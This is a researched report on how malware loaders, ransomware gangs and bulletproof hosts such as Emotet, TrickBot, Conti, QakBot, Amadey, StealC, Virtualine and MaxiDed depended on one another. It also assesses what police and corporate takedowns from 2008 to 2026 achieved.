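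### Separate businesses or one enterprise?

Researchers agreed more on the order of the attack than on who ran it. Separate businesses may have traded access to victims, or the three families may have belonged to one loose enterprise whose members divided the work.

CrowdStrike believed that a single criminal enterprise was behind TrickBot and Ryuk. In 2018 it gave Ryuk's operators their own name but described them as a subgroup of Wizard Spider, its name for the gang behind TrickBot. In June 2019 it concluded with high confidence that the core gang ran Ryuk itself, and dropped the separate name. It cited "further evidence" but did not describe it. It continued to treat Emotet's operators as a separate group, but called them an "avid supporter" of Wizard Spider.

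Intel 471 described a looser arrangement in April 2020. It believed one group probably ran TrickBot as a service for a few highly skilled criminals, each with their own methods. Ryuk's operators could have been among these customers. Both accounts could be true if TrickBot's operators used it themselves and also rented it to others.

Emotet looked more like a separate business. Its operators delivered several competing banking trojans, and Symantec found no sign that any customer had exclusive use of the service. TrickBot also had several other distributors. But separate businesses can still work together closely, and TrickBot installed Emotet on three occasions, which suggests that at least one TrickBot customer was more than an ordinary buyer.

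Similar code was not enough to determine how many groups were involved. Trend Micro's *URSNIF, EMOTET, DRIDEX and BitPaymer Gangs Linked by a Similar Loader* found similarities among the loaders of four malware families and interpreted them as signs that different developers and operators had divided the work. Symantec had found the same packer on Emotet and QakBot but concluded that separate groups controlled them.

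Shared code can mislead people about who is behind an attack, as it did with Ryuk. Ryuk was based on Hermes, ransomware used in a 2017 bank robbery in Taiwan. Some researchers had blamed North Korea for the robbery, so suspicion fell on North Korea when Ryuk appeared. But Hermes had been for sale on criminal forums for $300. In January 2019, SC Media's *Ryuk ransomware linked to Emotet and TrickBot trojans* named four security companies that now connected Ryuk with a wider criminal scheme, while other researchers thought it was too early to say who was responsible.

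On the evidence available by the end of 2020, TrickBot and Ryuk probably belonged to one gang or to very close partners, and Emotet's operators were probably a separate business that worked with them regularly. If so, TrickBot's help to Ryuk was mostly a division of labour within a gang, and the clearest case of one group helping another was Emotet's delivery of TrickBot. By February 2022, according to *TrickBot operators slowly abandon the botnet and replace it with Emotet* (2022), Intel 471 had "high confidence" that the operators of TrickBot and Emotet were working closely together, though that still did not make them one business.

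Before 2021, researchers could watch servers send out programs and reconstruct the order of an attack, but they could not see the agreements or payments behind it. Messages later leaked from the Conti ransomware gang helped explain these. Researchers also could not tell how much Ryuk needed Emotet. TrickBot had other ways onto a network, and by October 2020 Ryuk's operators could also get in through a newer loader, BazarLoader. In CISA's *Ransomware Activity Targeting the Healthcare and Public Health Sector*, US agencies warned hospitals that TrickBot and BazarLoader often led to ransomware.

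Emotet's unexplained silence in the summer of 2019 was too short to test this. Intruders could spend months inside a network before using Ryuk, so they could have kept attacking organisations that Emotet had infected in the spring. The police action in January 2021 stopped Emotet for most of a year, long enough for its customers to run out of old infections.

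## Emotet's removal and return, and the loaders that replaced it

Between October 2020 and November 2025, companies and police acted against most of the loaders that ransomware gangs had relied on. Each takedown is a rough test of how much the loader's customers depended on it, although gangs also stop for other reasons.

### The TrickBot disruption of October 2020

The first attempt to break up TrickBot used the botnet's own servers. On September 22, 2020, Intel 471 saw the servers send infected machines a false configuration that told each machine to contact its own address for commands. Machines that accepted it could no longer reach the operators. The operators repaired the servers later that day but had probably lost several thousand machines, and the servers sent another false configuration on October 1. The Washington Post, citing four US officials, later reported that US Cyber Command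 was trying to disrupt the botnet.

Microsoft began a separate action on October 12 with a court order against TrickBot servers in the United States. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 core servers they identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By October 18, 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%, had been disabled.

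That percentage covers only the servers Microsoft knew about. On October 12, Intel 471 found that TrickBot's operators were directing infected machines to 50 addresses, only four of which were on Microsoft's first list. It saw no significant effect on the botnet. The action later had more effect. SecurityWeek reports that by October 20 Intel 471 had found new TrickBot servers unable to respond to infected machines.

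Microsoft also saw TrickBot's operators try, within about a week, to use a competing criminal group to deliver programs that TrickBot had previously delivered. Microsoft did not name the group and expected the arrangement to work less well than TrickBot had.

TrickBot recovered, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries over roughly the next 11 months. Microsoft's stated aim was only to keep TrickBot from supporting ransomware attacks around the US election on November 3. Microsoft believed the operators were spending most of their time on new servers instead of new attacks, so the action may have achieved that aim even though the botnet survived.

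### BazarLoader and the move from Ryuk to Conti

Ryuk's operators had another loader, BazarLoader. It reached victims through phishing emails, which usually linked to a file on a free hosting site. Researchers attributed it to TrickBot's developers because it resembled another of their tools and used some of the same servers. Four of the 18 addresses on Microsoft's list had been used to control both BazarLoader and TrickBot. If the attribution is right, the gang could replace TrickBot without making a deal with anyone.

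Ryuk attacks did not fall after the disruption. Trend Micro's *Ryuk 2020* reports little or no Ryuk activity from May to September 2020, before Microsoft acted. On October 27, two weeks into Microsoft's action, ransomware described as a new variant of Ryuk struck three hospitals in St. Lawrence County, New York. The intruders may have entered through BazarLoader or an older TrickBot infection, and the timing alone does not show which. But Ryuk's operators still had access to victims after the disruption.

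The gang was still using BazarLoader at the end of the year. DomainTools' *Holiday Bazar* describes a December 21 campaign in which intruders moved quickly from the first infection to preparing a ransomware attack. DomainTools linked the campaign to the TrickBot gang but could not confirm which ransomware the intruders meant to use.

Conti, a newer ransomware family, began to spread in 2020 and largely replaced Ryuk over the following year. Its operators copied a victim's files before locking them and threatened to publish them unless the victim paid. Ladutska and colleagues cite an FBI count of about 400 organisations hit by Conti, 290 of them in the United States, and report that the FBI named TrickBot as one of the ways Conti reached its victims.

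The change of name matters when analysts use takedowns as tests. An analyst who counted only Ryuk attacks would see a decline in 2021 and might credit the actions against TrickBot and Emotet. But if the same people had switched to Conti, that switch would explain most of the decline.

### Ten months without Emotet

Emotet's takedown in January 2021 went much further than Microsoft's action against TrickBot. Police took control of several hundred servers and, as Boyarchuk and colleagues recount, Ukrainian police arrested two people who had run part of the network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. This total covers nine and a half months, so the operators probably controlled fewer machines at any one time.

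The police used Emotet's update system to cut off the operators. They replaced the Emotet file on its servers with one of their own, and infected machines downloaded it at their next scheduled update. The new file blocked the operators from contacting the machines, and in April an uninstaller removed Emotet. Any other malware that Emotet had installed stayed on the machines.

A company that Emotet had infected with TrickBot in December 2020 could still have it in February 2021. Attacks in the first months after the takedown are therefore weak evidence of how much Emotet's customers needed it.

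The later months are more informative because they show that TrickBot could spread without Emotet. Ladutska and colleagues found 223 TrickBot campaigns in the six months before their report, including one that started on July 26, 2021, and used 79 internet addresses. TrickBot was still reaching new machines half a year after Emotet's removal. These figures don't show whether it spread more slowly than before, because they include no comparable count from before the takedown.

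Ladutska and colleagues also point out that TrickBot was the most prevalent malware family in May, June and September 2021. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because TrickBot had been second only to Emotet in 2020 and could have moved into first place when Emotet was removed, without infecting any more machines.

Emotet's other customers also had alternatives. Sophos had listed ten families that commonly followed an Emotet infection, including the ransomware families BitPaymer, GandCrab and Ryuk. Boyarchuk and colleagues write that BazarLoader and IcedID filled Emotet's place for a time. When IcedID first appeared in 2017, four years earlier, Emotet had usually delivered it. Ecologists would call Emotet's help to IcedID and TrickBot facultative, because both could spread without it.

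### TrickBot reinstalls Emotet

On November 14, 2021, researchers at a subsidiary of the German security company G DATA noticed that TrickBot was trying to install a new file on infected machines. Their automatic system identified the file as Emotet. They doubted this because Emotet had been gone for ten months, so they checked the file by hand. On their blog, cyber.wtf (2021), they reported that the file communicated much as Emotet had and disguised its code in the same style, although its encryption was different.

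TrickBot had installed Emotet before. Intel 471 saw it do so in early 2020, and Microsoft's October 2020 list of addresses included a server, last active on September 24, from which TrickBot downloaded Emotet. Emotet still had a large botnet of its own then, but in November 2021 it had none. According to G DATA (2021), the police had apparently destroyed the old botnet for good, and the new Emotet relied on TrickBot's infrastructure.

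The file was created about 35 minutes before the researchers saw several TrickBot botnets distributing it, according to its internal timestamp. Criminals can falsify such timestamps, but if this one is accurate, whoever prepared the new Emotet could get TrickBot's operators to distribute it almost immediately. That suggests close cooperation, but it doesn't prove that one gang ran both, because an ordinary customer of a loader service might get distribution just as quickly.

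Emotet needed TrickBot's help only briefly. A timeline by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows Emotet sending its own malicious emails again on November 15, the day after TrickBot began to install it. The operators put Emotet's spam program on newly infected machines, which could then help infect others. Ladutska and colleagues estimated that Emotet's activity soon reached at least half its January 2021 level and continued to rise in December.

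Emotet spreads by email, so it needed machines to send the email from, and TrickBot supplied the first ones. Emotet's operators might have managed without TrickBot by renting servers or buying installations, but that would probably have taken more time or money. TrickBot's help mattered most at the start, when Emotet had no machines of its own.

The relationship between Emotet and TrickBot had now reversed. By February 2022 TrickBot had stopped infecting new victims, and *TrickBot operators slowly abandon the botnet and replace it with Emotet* describes signs that its operators were moving infected machines to other botnets, including Emotet. The operators closed TrickBot about 16 months after Microsoft's action without a takedown forcing them to, apparently because they had better tools.

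### What the Conti leaks showed

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Conti gang announced support for the Russian government. Two days later, an anonymous leaker began publishing tens of thousands of the gang's internal chat messages, which gave outsiders their first detailed view of the people behind these programs.

The messages described an organization much like an ordinary company, with managers, recruiters, and programmers on monthly salaries. A senior figure who called himself Stern directed work on both TrickBot and Conti. The same managers assigned and paid for the work on both, which is much stronger evidence of a single enterprise than shared code or a shared server. This supports CrowdStrike's earlier conclusion that TrickBot's core gang also ran its own ransomware, and is compatible with Intel 471's view that TrickBot had outside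 customers.

Emotet's relationship to Conti is less clear. The leaked messages show Conti members working with the people who ran Emotet, and Boyarchuk and colleagues write that "many believe" Conti members pushed for its return. Intel 471's judgement that TrickBot's and Emotet's operators worked closely together predates the leak, so it rests on separate evidence. Check Point suggested only that some of Emotet's old partners might have taken part in its return.

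The leaked messages come from Conti's side of the relationship, identify people by nickname, and leave out whatever members discussed elsewhere. They support the view that a single enterprise ran TrickBot, BazarLoader, Ryuk and Conti, with Emotet as a close and probably separate partner.

When TrickBot's operators switched to BazarLoader, they replaced one of their own tools with another. Emotet's removal is therefore a better test than the earlier takedowns of whether one group depended on another, and the TrickBot operators' business survived it intact.

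### QakBot and its replacements

QakBot, the banking trojan that Emotet had once delivered, became a major carrier itself, used by ransomware groups including Conti, REvil, Egregor and Black Basta. Courthouse News, citing the Justice Department, reports that QakBot's administrators received fees between October 2021 and April 2023 linked to about $58 million in ransom payments. If the administrators took a share of each ransom, they had a direct interest in their customers' success, as Symantec had suspected Emotet's operators did.

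In August 2023, the FBI and police in six other countries took down QakBot. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and instructed the infected machines to download an uninstaller. It identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

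The operation removed the botnet but left most of the people behind it in place. Within weeks, email campaigns much like QakBot's were delivering two other loaders, DarkGate and Pikabot. Both already existed, so distributors didn't have to wait for someone to write a replacement. New emails carrying QakBot itself appeared on a small scale that December. In May 2025, US prosecutors accused the man they considered QakBot's leader of continuing to help ransomware gangs attack companies after the takedown, using methods that did not need the botnet.

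Black Basta, one of QakBot's best-known customers, also continued to attack organisations after August 2023. QakBot had made its work easier, but the gang could get into networks by other means. It is hard to estimate how many more victims it would have had with QakBot, because ransomware gangs publicly name only some victims, usually those that have not paid.

### Operation Endgame

In Operation Endgame, which began in 2024, police tried to disable several loaders at once, which would leave customers with fewer alternatives. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) describes the operation as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown.

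| Action | Families named | Servers | Domains | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | more than 100 | more than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, QakBot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, TrickBot, WarmCookie | more than 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |

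Operation Endgame's first action ran from May 27 to 29, 2024 (Riehle, 2024, *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*). Police made four arrests, three in Ukraine and one in Armenia (Fortune, 2024). The loaders had served a large part of the ransomware trade. The Record reports links to at least 15 ransomware groups, including Black Basta, REvil and Conti. REvil and Conti had already closed by then, so the list includes past customers as well as current ones.

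The market had adapted quickly by the time of the second action, in May 2025. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that the action partly targeted successors to malware police had already taken down. One of these was Latrodectus, which researchers connected with IcedID's developers. It appeared in late 2023, about six months before police disabled IcedID, so the developers may have been planning to replace IcedID anyway, in which case the takedown only hastened the change.

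The third action mostly targeted other kinds of malware. Its targets were Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data, VenomRAT, which gives a criminal remote control of a computer, and the Elysium botnet. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that investigators found login data for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets that the thieves had not yet emptied. Seizing that data may have prevented losses, but it has little bearing on whether ransomware gangs could still find loaders. The campaign continued in 2026 with action against Amadey and StealC.

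The counts of servers and domains do not measure these effects either. Between May 2024 and November 2025, the number of servers rose about tenfold while the number of domains fell by 99%, mostly because the police were targeting different kinds of operation. Criminals can also replace a rented server much more easily than they can replace an experienced programmer, so arrests may matter more than the number of servers or domains.

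### Which effects lasted

Some loaders came back after police acted against them. Police targeted Bumblebee in May 2024 and again a year later. It was already in decline before the first action, as Spamhaus, which tracks spam and botnets, had described the 2024 targets as including only the "remnants" of Bumblebee. Police targeted DanaBot in May 2025, and TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that it had resurfaced by November.

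TrickBot and QakBot stayed inactive for longer. Spamhaus notes that neither was actively operating in May 2025, when the police listed both among their targets and prosecutors charged people connected with them. The takedown is the most likely cause of QakBot's inactivity, since the loader never regained its former scale. TrickBot survived its takedown, and its operators later chose to shut it down. Of the two, only QakBot is good evidence that a takedown can put a loader out of operation for good.

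A takedown that does lasting damage to a loader may only briefly interrupt its customers. To detect a lasting effect on those customers, researchers would need to compare their attacks before and after the takedown with those of gangs that used other loaders. Researchers can do something similar with spam because email providers count it every day, but there is no such public count of a loader's secret installations. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware delivery operations, cites research that found significant reductions in spam around the time of a takedown.

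Ransom payments are easier to follow, because many pass through cryptocurrency accounts that outsiders can see. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, first estimated that victims paid about 35% less in 2024 than in 2023, with most of the fall in the second half of the year. That timing is consistent with an effect from Endgame's first action in May, but also with two earlier events that had nothing to do with loaders. In February, police disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware services, and in March the operators of another, BlackCat, disappeared with their affiliates' money. More victims were also refusing to pay. If victims keep better backups, a gang can earn less from the same number of attacks, whichever loader it uses.

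## Amadey and StealC, 2018 to 2026

Emotet's operators ran their own botnet and chose which customers' programs it would install. Amadey and StealC have separate developers, and both leave that choice to the criminals who use their products. One customer can use Amadey to get onto a machine and StealC to steal the passwords stored there, so Amadey can help StealC spread even if the two developers have never been in touch.

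### What each program does

Microsoft (2026) dates Amadey to 2018 or earlier. Criminals have used it to deliver StealC, other password stealers, programs that mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computer and, in some cases, ransomware. Amadey spread mainly through phishing emails, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. Once on a machine, it schedules itself to run again, reports details such as which antivirus products it finds, and waits for commands.

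StealC went on sale in January 2023, according to *StealC You Later* (2026), by Proofpoint and IBM X-Force, IBM's security research group. Affiliates who buy it install its control panel on their own servers, so the family has many separate command-and-control servers.

Affiliates can use the stolen passwords themselves or sell them. Microsoft reports that the data from one infected machine usually sells for $10 to $50, though some Russian markets charge as little as $2. A buyer may use a password to enter a company's network within two or three days, or leave it unused for months. StealC can therefore help a ransomware gang without installing any software for it.

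Each program can also do part of the other's job. Amadey has add-ons that steal passwords, and StealC can install other programs after it finishes stealing. The main difference is that Amadey is designed to stay on the machine, while StealC can delete itself when it is done. An affiliate who wants both a quick theft and lasting access has a reason to use the two together.

In December 2025, the security company Trellix described an attack in which Amadey infected a machine, contacted its own command-and-control server and downloaded StealC from a hacked server where an organisation stored software code. The hacked server's long-established domain made the download look legitimate. StealC then contacted a different command-and-control server from Amadey's.

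### How Microsoft connected them

Microsoft had been tracking Amadey while European police investigated StealC, and they combined their data. Each copy of the malware contained the disguised addresses of its command-and-control servers. Microsoft's investigators used AI tools, including its Copilot assistant, to decode these addresses and write software that checked which servers were active. The company says this reduced hours or days of work to minutes. It identified more than 200 command-and-control domains and internet addresses and concluded that Amadey and StealC relied on the same infrastructure.

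In its announcement, Microsoft does not explain how closely the two programs were linked. "The same infrastructure" could mean that one server controlled both, or only that their users rented servers from the same companies, which would be a much weaker connection.

On June 10, 2026, Microsoft filed a civil lawsuit in a federal court in Miami against five defendants it could not name. They included operators of both services and some of their affiliates, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). Microsoft sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a US law against organised crime. It argued that the shared infrastructure made Amadey and StealC part of a single conspiracy, so it could pursue people connected with either one in the same case.

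A single case also let Microsoft act against both programs at once. If it had disabled only Amadey, affiliates could have kept using StealC and found another loader to deliver it. According to the filings in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the court issued a temporary restraining order on June 11, before the June takedown and while the case was still secret, and a preliminary injunction on July 7. Neither order is a finding after a trial that a conspiracy existed.

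### Common customers or cooperation?

Because StealC's affiliates run their own control panels, one affiliate could put an Amadey panel and a StealC panel on the same server. An investigator would then find shared infrastructure even if the developers of Amadey and StealC had never been in contact. Two unrelated affiliates could also appear to share infrastructure if they rented from the same bulletproof host.

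Some direct evidence suggests that Amadey and StealC have customers in common. Proofpoint and IBM X-Force found identical files delivered through both, and took this as a sign that some StealC affiliates also used other loaders and stealers. A loader that can install any program will work with StealC whether or not its developer had StealC in mind, so compatibility alone doesn't show that such tools "are designed to work together", as Microsoft claims they are.

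Criminals can use the same service without being allies. In early 2026, Proofpoint and IBM X-Force found a security flaw in StealC's control panel. Police later used the flaw to search and seize StealC servers, and evidence from the investigation suggests that an affiliate may have used it to steal data from other affiliates.

Messages or payments between the developers would be much better evidence of cooperation. The Conti leaks contain such evidence for TrickBot and Conti, but neither Microsoft's announcement nor Proofpoint's report cites anything similar for Amadey and StealC. Shared customers are enough to explain what the two companies describe. Microsoft's legal argument may still succeed, since Microsoft does not claim that the developers knew each other.

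### Posing as a StealC infection

To find out what affiliates installed on their victims' machines, Proofpoint and IBM X-Force built an emulator, a program that imitates StealC's network traffic. They collected as many copies of StealC as they could and extracted the server addresses and encryption keys. The emulator then registered with each control panel as a newly infected machine and requested programs to install. If the affiliate had set any up, the panel returned their web addresses, and the researchers downloaded the programs and ran them in a sealed environment.

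The emulator works like Caballero and colleagues' milkers, except that a StealC panel belongs to one affiliate instead of serving many clients. The emulator therefore recorded what individual affiliates had chosen to install, or had agreed to install for someone else.

The researchers list 16 malware families that StealC delivered, in many cases by first downloading another loader that fetched the final program. The families include rival password stealers such as RedLine and Vidar, the cryptocurrency miner XMRig, and at least four loaders, among them Amadey. The researchers do not report how often each family appeared, so it is unclear how much any of them depended on StealC.

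Amadey also delivers StealC, so each program helps the other spread. But each delivery takes place on a machine that one of the two has already infected, so this does not create the runaway growth that is possible when two self-spreading programs help each other. Even if every infection with one program led to infection with the other, each would reach only the machines that either had infected to begin with. To reach more machines, the affiliates would need more phishing emails or fake downloads, which their extra income could help pay for.

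StealC sometimes installed a second copy of StealC, possibly because one affiliate was selling installations to another. Microsoft found that a new copy waits if another is already running on the machine, so the two would not necessarily interfere with each other.

### From StealC to LockBit Black

In one case the emulator led the researchers to ransomware:

1. A StealC panel supplied the address of XTinyLoader, another loader.
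2. XTinyLoader downloaded LockBit Black, a version of the LockBit ransomware.

On a real victim's computer, StealC would have sent the stolen passwords to the affiliate before the first of these steps, and LockBit Black could have locked the files after the second.

The chain looks like the one from Emotet to TrickBot to Ryuk, but people installed Ryuk by hand after days or months inside a company's network. Proofpoint doesn't describe any such manual work here. The affiliate may have been willing to lock any computer he could reach, however small the ransom.

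It is also unclear how many criminals were involved. One affiliate may have used all three programs, or sold the machine to someone who used XTinyLoader to install ransomware. The name LockBit does not settle this, because somebody leaked the software for building LockBit Black in 2022, and criminals outside the LockBit gang have been able to use it since.

Proofpoint calls ransomware an "edge case" in its research, meaning a rare payload, but StealC may have contributed to many more ransomware attacks through the passwords it stole. A gang that buys one of these passwords can log in to a company's network without using StealC to install anything, so the emulator would not detect the connection.

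### The June 2026 takedown

Police and companies disabled the servers between June 15 and 19, according to Eurojust. The action also covered SocGholish, a loader in use since 2017. Its operators hacked websites, mostly WordPress sites, and showed visitors a fake browser update that installed the loader. Police cleaned 14,971 of these sites. They link SocGholish to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp. Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* also names LockBit and RansomHub as ransomware groups that have entered networks through SocGholish.

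| Action | Family | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Amadey and StealC | 296 | 66 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish | 30 | 76 |
| June 2026 | Total | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | StealC | 102 | none listed |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT | 120 | 39 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader | 14 | 218 |
| November 2026 | Total | 235 | 257 |

The SocGholish figures come from subtracting Proofpoint's count for Amadey and StealC from Operation Endgame's total. They add up to 106, the number of SocGholish servers and domains police had announced a few days earlier. The announcements often give only the combined total, but Microsoft's finding about shared infrastructure concerned only Amadey and StealC.

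Microsoft linked more than 140,000 infected computers to Amadey and StealC in the first two weeks of May, before the takedown. By June 24, it had identified more than 18,000 victim computers and cut them off from the criminals who controlled them.

Subtracting the 18,000 from the original 140,000 does not give the number of computers left infected, because the counts cover different periods and StealC can delete itself after stealing a victim's data. A computer that StealC infected in early May might have had nothing left to disconnect in June, although criminals still had its owner's passwords. Microsoft's lawsuit also dealt mainly with StealC's servers in the United States, while Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, helped police seize and sinkhole domains elsewhere.

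A third count comes from records seized by Dutch police, which cover July 4, 2025, to June 16, 2026, and include data stolen from about 385,000 devices, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). That averages about 15,500 devices every two weeks, roughly a ninth of Microsoft's figure for early May. Amadey may account for much of the difference. The police may also have had records from only some of the affiliates' panels, and Microsoft may have counted machines that had been infected for some time.

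### StealC's return

StealC's operators rebuilt their network after the June takedown. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators traced the new servers to Virtualine, a bulletproof host that the FBI and European police had shut down in October. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* (Network Security Magazine) reports that only part of StealC had moved there.

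*Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (CNews, 2026, in Russian) cites TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. TRM found that StealC's operators had dealt with the hosting provider Virtualine in 2026, and the payments suggested a regular arrangement. Payments are better evidence of a business relationship than a shared internet address, but these don't connect StealC with Amadey or Virtualine's other customers.

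In November 2026, police in nine countries acted against StealC again, and also against Gootloader and CastleRAT. The server counts for the three families add up to 236, one more than the announced total. Two families may have shared a server, or someone may have miscounted.

CastleRAT, known since 2025, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Gootloader's operators hid their loader in fake legal documents on hacked websites, many of them built with WordPress. SocGholish's operators had also relied on hacked WordPress sites, but WordPress is so common that this is weak evidence of a link between the two.

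US officials connected Gootloader with specific ransomware attacks. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) cites Justice Department figures of at least 25,000 infected computers worldwide, at least 44 ransomware victims in the United States and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. German investigators put the number of infected computers in the millions, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026). The US figure is a minimum, so the two estimates are compatible, but the number of computers Gootloader infected remains very uncertain.

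Investigators also recovered about 6.4 million logins stolen from more than 40,000 victims of the November families. They did not say how many of these StealC had stolen since June, so the figure does not show how far StealC's business had recovered.

StealC's return is a weak test of how much it needed Amadey. The June action hit both programs at once, and the November announcement did not mention Amadey, which may have been inactive or not a target that time. But StealC's affiliates had other ways to reach victims, including phishing emails, fake copies of popular software and websites that trick people into running a harmful command. Amadey's help was probably useful to StealC but not essential.

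Police announced no arrests in November, but Network Security Magazine reports that Dutch police were still investigating Gootloader's main suspect. StealC's developers, who had rebuilt once in less than five months, were still free to try again.

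## Bulletproof hosts and crypters that unrelated families share

Virtualine, the bulletproof host that StealC's operators turned to after the June 2026 takedown, made little of its money from malware. CNews reports that 2% of its income came from malware hosting and 4.8% from ransomware gangs. Another 16.6% came from sextortion schemes, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures, and 12.8% from services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency. Its largest customer was an online drug market that TRM Labs links to Russia. StealC's operators had no reason to know the people who ran the market, but the market's payments helped keep their host in business.

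Suppose a bulletproof host spends $10,000 a month on staff and network connections, however many customers it has, and another $50 a month on each server. With 100 customers renting one server each, it must charge each of them $150 a month to cover its costs. With 1,000 customers, it can charge $60. Each customer pays less because of the others, but if one of the thousand leaves, the rest pay only about a cent more. Losing a customer that covers a large part of the fixed costs, as the drug market may have done at Virtualine, would raise prices far more.

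Customers can also endanger one another. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports that from January 2026 police in three countries, a child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer warned Virtualine about child sexual abuse material on a forum it hosted. Virtualine's rules banned such material, but the company kept the forum online and helped its operators build a new site. The forum became central to the American case against Virtualine. When police acted in October, customers unconnected to the forum lost their servers too.

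### How the hosting business works

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks and filled them with criminal customers, so defenders could easily recognise them and either block the whole network or persuade its carriers to disconnect it. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* examines how later hosts instead rented servers and internet addresses from legitimate companies and resold them. This scattered their criminal customers among honest ones, so blocking a whole network would have cut off many innocent users.

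Some hosts also use front companies. In March 2026 Virtualine began selling an "additional protection plan" to customers who were worried about the police. It promised that if it received an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on. The month before, the security company Silent Push had seen a larger move, when servers began to shift from Railnet, a known bulletproof host, to Omegatech, a newly registered network. Omegatech was one of the names Virtualine used.

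Hosts can also share suppliers. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* reports that one German company provided network connections and data-centre services to Virtualine, Railnet and the Russian host Aeza. A decision by that company could therefore have affected all of a criminal's servers, even if he had spread them across the three hosts to avoid depending on one.

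### McColo and the spam that came back

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Its customers included the operators of six major botnets, which together sent most of the world's spam. On November 11, 2008, its two network carriers cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. The infected computers still worked but could no longer get instructions from the botnets' operators.

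Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After the shutdown, spam dropped sharply while legitimate email stayed fairly steady. For a few of those customers, a filter rejected email to addresses that did not exist. It rejected 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

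Estimates of the worldwide drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, put it at 70%, and Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put it at about 60%. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of the botnets' messages.

McColo got back online for a few hours on November 15 through a reseller of another carrier's network. According to Spamhaus, the same botnets resumed sending spam until the new carrier cut the connection. The spam's return is unusually good evidence that the botnets depended on McColo, though it doesn't show that they depended on one another.

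The operators soon found new hosts. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks. According to eWeek, the operators of the Mega-D botnet spent about three weeks setting up new control servers and reconnecting their machines. By then, it reports, spam had doubled from its lowest point. By the second half of March 2009, Google (2009) was seeing as much spam as before the shutdown.

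The total had recovered, but a security executive told Silicon UK that Srizbi never did, whereas Rustock was hurt immediately and then rebuilt. In January 2009, Prince (2009) reported that another botnet, Cutwail, had grown and controlled about 175,000 computers. Some of the recovery therefore came from botnets that grew after Srizbi's collapse. Botnets that share a host may help pay its bills, but they also compete for the same customers, so one can benefit when another fails.

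### Inside MaxiDed

McColo's finances are not public, but police seized the records of a later host, MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of this data, including orders, payments and prices. The researchers checked samples against outside sources, including payment records that police had obtained separately.

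MaxiDed worked as a marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers that belonged to legitimate hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse they would allow on each. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. The customer did not know a merchant was involved. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, but 15 of them supplied half of the servers sold for abuse.

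Servers that allowed abuse cost more, but not by as much as earlier reports about bulletproof hosting had suggested. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it did not. Prices rose with the type of abuse:

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
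| Double VPNs or dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Link spam, gambling, counterfeit medicines or ignoring copyright complaints | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Sending traffic with a false source address | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

Customers who paid more got permission for abuse more than protection from shutdown. Hosting companies shut down 19% of the servers in the most expensive group early, compared with 16% of those that allowed no abuse. The second figure is high partly because some customers abused these cheaper servers anyway. Customers paid in advance and got no refund after a shutdown, so they rented servers for shorter periods when the work was riskier. Noroozian and colleagues therefore thought "bulletproof" was misleading and preferred "agile abuse enablers".

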